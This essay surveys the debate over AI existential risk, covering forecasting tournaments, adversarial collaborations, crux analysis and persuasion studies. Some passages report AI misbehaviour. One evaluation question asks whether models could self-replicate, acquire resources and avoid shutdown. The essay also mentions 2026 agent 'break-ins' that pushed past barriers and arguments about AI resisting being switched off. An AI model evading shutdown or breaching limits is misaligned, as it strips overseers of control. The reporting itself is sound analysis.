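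Pinker doubts that probabilities of doom mean anything. He noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five and at one in three, and called such figures "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). The podcaster Michael Shermer raised the same doubt when he introduced an interview with Pinker, asking where such precise-sounding estimates come from (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*).

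The estimates come from judgement, as Alexander has admitted, and the difference between 20% and 33% probably does reflect mood. But that difference hardly matters, because the more expensive precaution in the earlier calculation was worth taking at any risk above 0.2%. An estimate of 20% would have to be a hundred times too high before the precaution stopped being worthwhile. Calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate, so it needs support just as "one in five" does.

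Pinker could make the stronger complaint that no one can score these forecasters, since nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction. Shorter-term forecasts help, but slowly. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Wennerberg quotes, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment will have disrupted ordinary life through death, enslavement or war. Suppose you initially trust him and a skeptic who says 0.1% to the same degree. If the year passes without such a disruption, your confidence in Shlegeris should fall only from 50% to about 44%, because he too thought that outcome was likely. If the two gave the same odds on ten unrelated events and none happened, it would fall to about 10%.

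Pinker said that he attacks ideas and not people, which is mostly true of his letter but a little less true of his earlier remarks. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) printed his complaint that people worried about AI pile one dubious assumption on another, which is a criticism of their reasoning. But he also called this a "bad epistemic habit" that they share, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and who belongs to which community has no bearing on whether the assumptions are true. This is still much milder than the dirty attacks Alexander listed. Alexander answered a polite letter by promising to impugn its author's honour. He may have been badly treated, but readers who wanted to know about AI still had to get through the personal dispute.

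### Do they want the same thing?

Robbins, a literary scholar, wrote her piece as a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In it, she usefully points out that both men agree AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned.

Pinker and Alexander agree that AI poses dangers, but they agree less about regulation. Quillette ran Pinker's letter under a line that described the dangers of AI as real but doomerism as possibly counterproductive. By Robbins's own account, Pinker's safeguards include liability, payment for harm and an industry body with state backing, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. A company could accept all of Pinker's safeguards and still train larger models as fast as it liked.

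Her own satire contradicts the agreement about a ban. A few paragraphs later, she writes that Alexander sees only two futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one in which minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause. He objects there to advocates who put all or most of their effort into getting companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. So he probably wouldn't ban today's models, but he would forbid some future ones unless research caught up.

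Robbins also noticed that the two men disagree about how companies and governments will behave, which they could have usefully discussed without defining intelligence or defending their manners. Pinker takes comfort from the fact that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to give up that control. "The public sees a frightened man and a calm man", she wrote, and has little idea what they are quarrelling about.

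Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, shows what a skeptic can do instead. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and the world will change drastically soon after. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the people who believe this as charlatans, because many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records. He also uses testimony, but as a reason to take the claims seriously. He can then ask of each claim whether the advocates have the direction right while exaggerating the speed.

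### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

One accusation, partly about motives and partly about effects, is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. It goes back to a split between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

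People who work on AI ethics tend to focus on existing systems and the people they hurt, while people who work on AI safety tend to focus on what more capable systems might do. Both study systems that don't do what their makers promised, and many in both groups distrust the companies and want outsiders to inspect them. Some researchers belong to both groups and many to neither, but the two groups often have little contact. When Wennerberg asked at Paris Marx's book talk why activists worried about extinction from AI and protesters against data centers had so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

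At its best, the distraction charge needs no villains:

1. Journalists, legislators and donors have limited time and money.
2. Extinction is more dramatic than a biased hiring system, so it takes more than its share of both.
3. The remedies for extinction, such as licences for future models, do little for someone whom a biased system has turned down for a job.
4. So even sincere warnings leave present victims worse off.

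A company might welcome this result without having planned it, since rules about future models cost it nothing today. The warnings could still be true, but it is fair to ask anyone who repeats them in public to consider this effect when deciding whether to continue.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the premise about attention in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried people were about various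 dangers.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but not less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones, as did the Minnesota truck driver whose first concern was his job.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, which is that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. The sample is large enough that a sizeable effect would have been hard to miss. But reading a few headlines once isn't the same as reading them for months, and the experiments measured how members of the public felt. Legislators can hold only so many hearings and editors have limited space on the front page, so their attention can run out even if the public's worry doesn't.

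The weeks after Coxon's resignation would be a good place to look for that. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had over the previous year. The extra attention may have helped people who campaign about bias and jobs, or it may all have gone to extinction. Someone could find out by counting the news stories, hearings and bills about each kind of harm before and after 8 September.

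## Do long, structured exchanges bring the two sides closer?

Long, structured exchanges hardly bring the two sides closer on the chance of catastrophe. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half were experts on those dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, mostly a year or two ahead. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

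Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters had not materially changed each other's views. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If participants had weighed the evidence evenly, they should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suspect that they looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

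Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. He thought many participants barely knew the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute tried again with fewer people, more time and only one subject.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants in April and May 2023. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

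The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

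The participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, left either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

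Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring, so they would probably have lowered their estimates without the project. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed an estimate only to correct a typing error.

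The median gap shrank by about five percentage points, and the discussions account for only part of that. Small shifts are common in this kind of research. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

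The definition of catastrophe probably widened the gap at the start. It left out a permanent loss of control that people survive, which Bengio would count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for this reason, after deciding that a takeover was more likely than extinction. A less extreme question reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates but not the difference in percentage points. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

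Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. In a survey afterwards, participants on both sides listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. But the skeptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity would survive only if many things went right. A reader noticed this important omission when the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

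### How to tell whether a question is a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into questions that would have an answer by 2030. For each, a forecaster gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The chance of catastrophe if it didn't happen follows from these, because a forecaster's present estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones:

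P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's data and code, uses a skeptic with the alias Eve as its example. Eve put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. One question asked whether, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a security breach would also kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, and would still put catastrophe at 3% if it happened. Eve's estimate if it didn't happen must then be (3% − 15% × 3%) ÷ 85%, which is also 3%. Because neither answer would change Eve's estimate, the question has no value of information for Eve, however serious the attacks would be.

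The value of information is the average size of the change that a forecaster expects from learning the answer. If the answer would move an estimate from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is

*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This value is zero when *q* equals *p*, as it does for Eve. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the risk, often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%. They then compared each question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal with certainty whether the catastrophe will happen.

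Suppose Eve had answered that such attacks would raise the estimate to 10%.

| | If the attacks happen (15%) | If they don't (85%) | Value, as a share of the oracle's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's actual answers | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Imagined answers | 10% | 1.8% | about 8% |

The real questions were rarely as valuable as the imagined oracle question. The median value of each person's best question was 9.5% of the oracle's for the skeptics and 5.3% for the concerned group. Those figures are probably too high, because most answers were ten-minute guesses, and picking the best of more than thirty questions favors those whose value was overestimated by chance.

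Some favourite subjects of public debate were not cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of extinction risk at all on learning that US economic growth had averaged 4% a year, that the government required testing before release, or that Democrats and Republicans had split over AI. The most informative question for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The skeptics would change their estimates if the median superforecaster's estimate rose to 5%, and the concerned group would change theirs if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, though this would not affect the median skeptic's estimate.

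Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is just deference. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But it means that when an advocate cites an alignment researcher's alarm to a superforecaster, the superforecaster has already decided to ignore that evidence.

### The best crux they found

A separate measure ranked questions by how much they would bring pairs of opponents closer together. The top question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. Here are the estimates of the median pair, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

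| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the researchers combined these estimates into 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

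Yael and Blake would get closer only if years passed without evaluators finding dangerous abilities. That would somewhat reassure Yael, and Blake's view would not change. If evaluators found such abilities, Yael's alarm would grow much faster than Blake's, and the gap between them in percentage points would widen.

Skeptics aren't necessarily ignoring evidence. The median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect to be persuaded often. If they saw a 20% chance that the evidence would take them to 1%, their present estimate would already have to be at least 0.2%. A skeptic and an advocate who both reason well will each expect the other's estimate to move more.

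The study's weak point is that these results depend on people predicting their own future opinions. Concerned participants mostly expected policy changes to make little difference to them, but within weeks several lowered their estimates because of policy changes. On a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the median concerned participant's answer fell from 37% after ten minutes' thought to 17% after about an hour. Participants first treated the incidents as a reason to worry much more and later as a reason to worry less, perhaps because they imagined governments reacting.

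In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the abilities still to be tested. If AI is good at them, researchers could search thousands of possible cruxes instead of 33. Both sides would still have to accept the forecaster.

### Most of the gap lies further ahead

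The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline forecasts. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant intellectual work would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause a serious disaster within the next thousand years, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in people's satisfaction with their lives.

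| When the disaster happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that period | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

The skeptics expected trouble from AI to take longer to arrive, but they weren't confident that it would turn out well. They expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that would still need people, as with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a deliberate decision, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

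Agreement about the year 3000 deserves little weight because nobody has shown that people can forecast even a few decades of technological change. The broader question also includes milder disasters, which makes it easier for the two sides to agree.

The skeptics' answers matter for decisions now. The median skeptic's 1% chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity would justify even the more expensive precaution in the earlier calculation. Half of 1% of 60% is 0.3% of the loss, three times the precaution's cost. Several skeptics recognized this. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of that many deaths.

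### Which claim is extraordinary?

The groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof, because each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned group thought the same of the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

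Teshi, a concerned participant, explained that skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. Two people could therefore agree on the odds at every hurdle and still reach very different estimates. Suppose there are four hurdles, such as giving AI safe goals and noticing danger in time, and humanity has an independent 30% chance of failing at each. The probability of extinction is 0.8% if it requires failure at all four, but 76% if failure at any one is enough.

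The two sides could make progress by asking, for each hurdle, whether success there would make up for failure elsewhere. For example, they could ask whether good monitoring would protect us from an AI with bad goals. That is a question about causes, the most common kind of root disagreement in the podcast study.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about what the skeptics' resistance shows. One thought that concerned people have to use long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments any better, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, its supporters should doubt it. The objection is serious, but its strength depends on how good those people are at forecasting AI.

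### What has happened to the forecasts

The superforecasters have done badly on AI so far. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups on four measures of AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

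Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so this result favors his own view, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more mixed results from one survey. The median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, while the median for a hacking test was 20 points too low.

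These results count against the skeptics' sense of how fast AI improves, but much less against their estimates of catastrophe, because the skeptics of 2023 already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, an overall chance of 0.12% rises only to about 0.13% once powerful AI is certain. Nearly all their optimism concerns what happens afterwards, and a mathematics score is no evidence about whether AI will have dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, or how people will respond.

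The tournament produced a similar result. Participants whose short-run forecasts were more accurate were neither more nor less worried about the long run. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

The speed of AI development matters to skeptics whose optimism depends on having time. One of them, James, said his view would be very different if the question covered later centuries, since AI would need time to become dangerous and then to kill everyone. If developments he expected in the 2200s arrive in the 2050s, some of the risk he placed after 2100 should fall before 2100. Todd's findings give James a reason to raise his estimate, though they don't show by how much.

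### Agreement in writing

The most successful exchange so far left out the probability of catastrophe. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor and by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

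Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI will spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, which probably won't be before 2029 | The scenario's authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035; Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
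| Tests | AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much a high score shows about doing the actual job |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so it can't be the only defence | Whether other controls will still work on AI far more capable than people |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether such progress would run away or stall for lack of real-world data |

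They also agreed that AI must not control nuclear weapons or other critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that governments need more technical expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology, and the other side accepted that AI is a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI.

Each of these concessions is conditional, so the teams could agree on what would follow if strong AGI came without agreeing on whether it is coming. Defining the term also removed a lot of confusion, and the authors weren't trying to win over an audience. At a workshop in July 2025, three of the six, one from each team and Carlini, had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The statement therefore records agreement that already existed.

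Forecasts that both sides agree on can still be wrong. The authors jointly expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but an AI model has already solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They also expected automating parts of AI research to speed it up, but not dramatically, whereas Amodei now reports a sharp acceleration.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already acknowledged, in a footnote to the statement, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. They still expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory to prevent superintelligence. The two teams are working on measurements that would show early on whose prediction is coming true.

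## Which framings change the minds of informed skeptics?

Nobody has yet shown that any framing reliably changes the minds of informed skeptics. Campaigners and researchers have tested plenty of messages about AI risk, but mostly on members of the public, many of whom knew little about the subject. A message that persuades people because it's new to them won't work on informed skeptics.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event that both kinds of listener attended. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed objections with a moderator for about 35. Attendees who took the survey afterwards reported how much they had known about the arguments before that day.

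| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The ten self-described experts are too few to prove anything, and only two of them changed their estimates. The study had no comparison group, and Soares helped to write it. But the effect shrinks steadily as familiarity grows, and since all the groups began with similar estimates, this isn't because the more familiar people were already more worried.

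### Do experts doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments?

A machine learning researcher may know exactly how a language model works and never have read an argument about why one might resist being switched off. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure this gap. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

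- the alignment problem, or how to prevent misalignment;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors;
- instrumental convergence, the name for Bengio's point that some steps help with almost any goal;
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
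|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Almost two-thirds of these experts barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", which names a central argument on the advocates' side. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

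The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always turn off. Others saw it as an agent that people may fail to control. Respondents who knew the safety ideas were less likely to hold the tool view. For example, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

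The link doesn't show that learning the arguments makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same link, and some of them work in the field. The averages Field reports for safety researchers fit a group of only seven people, and their average agreement that we can always turn AI off is so low that none of the seven can have agreed. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight, and roughly four of them agreed about the off switch. If all seven safety researchers were among the 25, about four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. That is still well below 41%, so safety researchers explain only part of the gap.

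The test also measured vocabulary. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, so many evidently knew the idea without its name. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Someone can also know the arguments well and still reject them, as did the skeptics who spent 80 hours on the adversarial collaboration and barely changed their views.

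Field also ran a small experiment that assigned people to readings at random, so it could have shown cause and effect. One group read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, another read Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in general, and another read part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. A comparison group read a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was too small to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects.

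Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences between readings, of roughly one point or more on a five-point scale. It is good evidence that a five-minute excerpt doesn't convert experts, but it can't show whether one excerpt works slightly better than another. Respondents did find Russell's excerpt the most plausible.

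### Conversations with researchers

Longer conversations may change more minds. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes how Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in early 2022. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous and discussed the researchers' objections. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

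Those figures are much better than anything from the adversarial collaboration, but they measure something looser. A "lasting effect" could be small or even leave someone more skeptical, and nobody compared these researchers with a group that Gates hadn't interviewed. Gates also said that few people answered the invitations, which biased the sample towards friendly ones. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment before, so most of these experts could learn things in an hour that a well-read superforecaster already knew.

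Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 published machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety, and reported the results in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field, and their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. They liked least the essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which advocates tend to admire. They complained that such pieces were too philosophical, dwelt on fears and lacked empirical evidence.

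Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly mentions existential risk. Researchers may have liked it because agreeing with it required accepting less. The survey measured how much people liked and agreed with each piece, not whether it changed their minds, so an article on an unrelated subject might have won.

### Tests on the public

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts tested arguments like those in its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest gave the same answer.

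The researchers included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it raised their estimates only a little. With about 45 people per argument, much of the ranking is probably due to chance.

In a small early round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Informed skeptics already know the counterarguments, so this round is probably closer to their situation than the main one. In it, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A fairer test would also have included the advocates' replies, as one reader suggested.

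Campaigners often want people to act, which is a different aim from changing their estimate of the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers far from their own experience. That may be true of the public, but using it to explain why LeCun isn't worried would assume he is wrong without showing it.

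Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the 26% of surveyed members of the public who rejected a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other problems matter more. Explaining how AI might escape its makers doesn't answer this objection, because these people may never have denied that it could.

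### What persuasion research adds

The most impressive results on changing settled beliefs come from conversations between conspiracy believers and an AI model. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that these conversations reduced belief by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, very large effects for this kind of research. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) then investigated why the conversations work, in two experiments on 2,193 Americans.

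Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued against the theory, and the participant rated their confidence again. The first experiment varied one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI wants to change their minds | 9.1 |
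| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the gaps between the others may be due to chance. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. Among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, belief fell by 1.4 points.

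For both advocates and skeptics, these results suggest that persuasion depends mostly on specific facts that address a person's own reasons, and that being open about wanting to persuade does little harm. But the method won't carry over fully to AI risk. Facts can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory because the evidence already exists, whereas the root disagreements in the podcast study were mostly about causes or the future. For example, nobody can look up whether a superintelligent system would give warning signs.

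Having heard many counterarguments before made no detectable difference to the effect, but people who thought those counterarguments were weak moved less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation in perceived weakness. Informed skeptics nearly always think the counterarguments are weak. Even in the standard conversation, only 16.5% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. An AI with a good command of the literature could also make skeptics more worried or worried people less worried, and neither result would show who was right.

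In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Chenhao Tan and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. The first two challengers were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Some back-and-forth helped, but a challenger who was still arguing after about five rounds had almost no chance. Successful replies also tended to use different words from the original post, perhaps because they raised something its author hadn't considered. These people had asked strangers to change their minds, which public debaters rarely do, so the success rates won't carry over to public debates. But the pattern fits informed skeptics, who are unlikely to be persuaded by hearing a familiar argument again.

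*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang et al., 2016) analysed 108 debates in which the audience voted before and after, as at the Munk debate in Toronto. The sides that gained votes tended to spend the discussion addressing their opponents' points, while the losing sides kept promoting their own. This supports Byrnes's complaint that the Munk debaters answered questions nobody had asked. However, the study tracked audience votes and didn't measure whether any debaters changed their minds.

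### People who changed their minds

People who write about changing their minds are unusual, and they may be wrong about what persuaded them. Their accounts are anecdotes, but they show which arguments some well-read people found convincing.

The blogger behind Deep Dish had believed in AI doom since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* around 2016, and stopped mainly because of the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch argues that a mind either can create explanations or can't. People can, so a smarter machine could in principle explain to us anything it understood. A machine with that ability could also reason about morality and improve its views, as people have. The blogger added that language models, unlike living things, have nothing at stake and so would never become real agents.

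Hundreds of readers replied, and in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the writer conceded that a mind thinking vastly faster than ours would have a big advantage even if it had to stop for experiments, and ended up favouring caution and "slightly closer to the doomer camp". One commenter had argued that an AI needn't have goals of its own if it behaves as though it does. The break-ins of 2026 support this argument, since the agents had nothing at stake and still pushed past barriers.

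The political writer Richard Hanania said that talking to Steven Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson, both skeptical of AI doom, "shifted my views quite a bit". He already knew both men, so trust may have mattered as much as their arguments.

Others, such as Sarah Constantin, moved towards concern. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew the core of her 2023 post "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer". She had thought that machine learning lacked some special ingredient of human intelligence and that the industry was too timid to look for it. She changed her mind after investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into robots trained with AI, which she had expected nobody to fund. She came to think that companies would eventually build minds as intelligent as ours, but she still doubted that the models of the time had real goals, hadn't decided whether human-level AI would mean doom, and said that emotionally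 she still wasn't worried.

*The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes a bigger change, from excitement about AI to extreme concern. Many small observations led to it, rather than any single argument. Early language models seemed to understand human morality, so Borretti hoped that alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem. Developers then began relying on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. Borretti thinks this has made models more capable, harder to understand and more misaligned. After watching people let AI write their papers and settle their arguments, Borretti also came to expect that they would willingly hand control to it.

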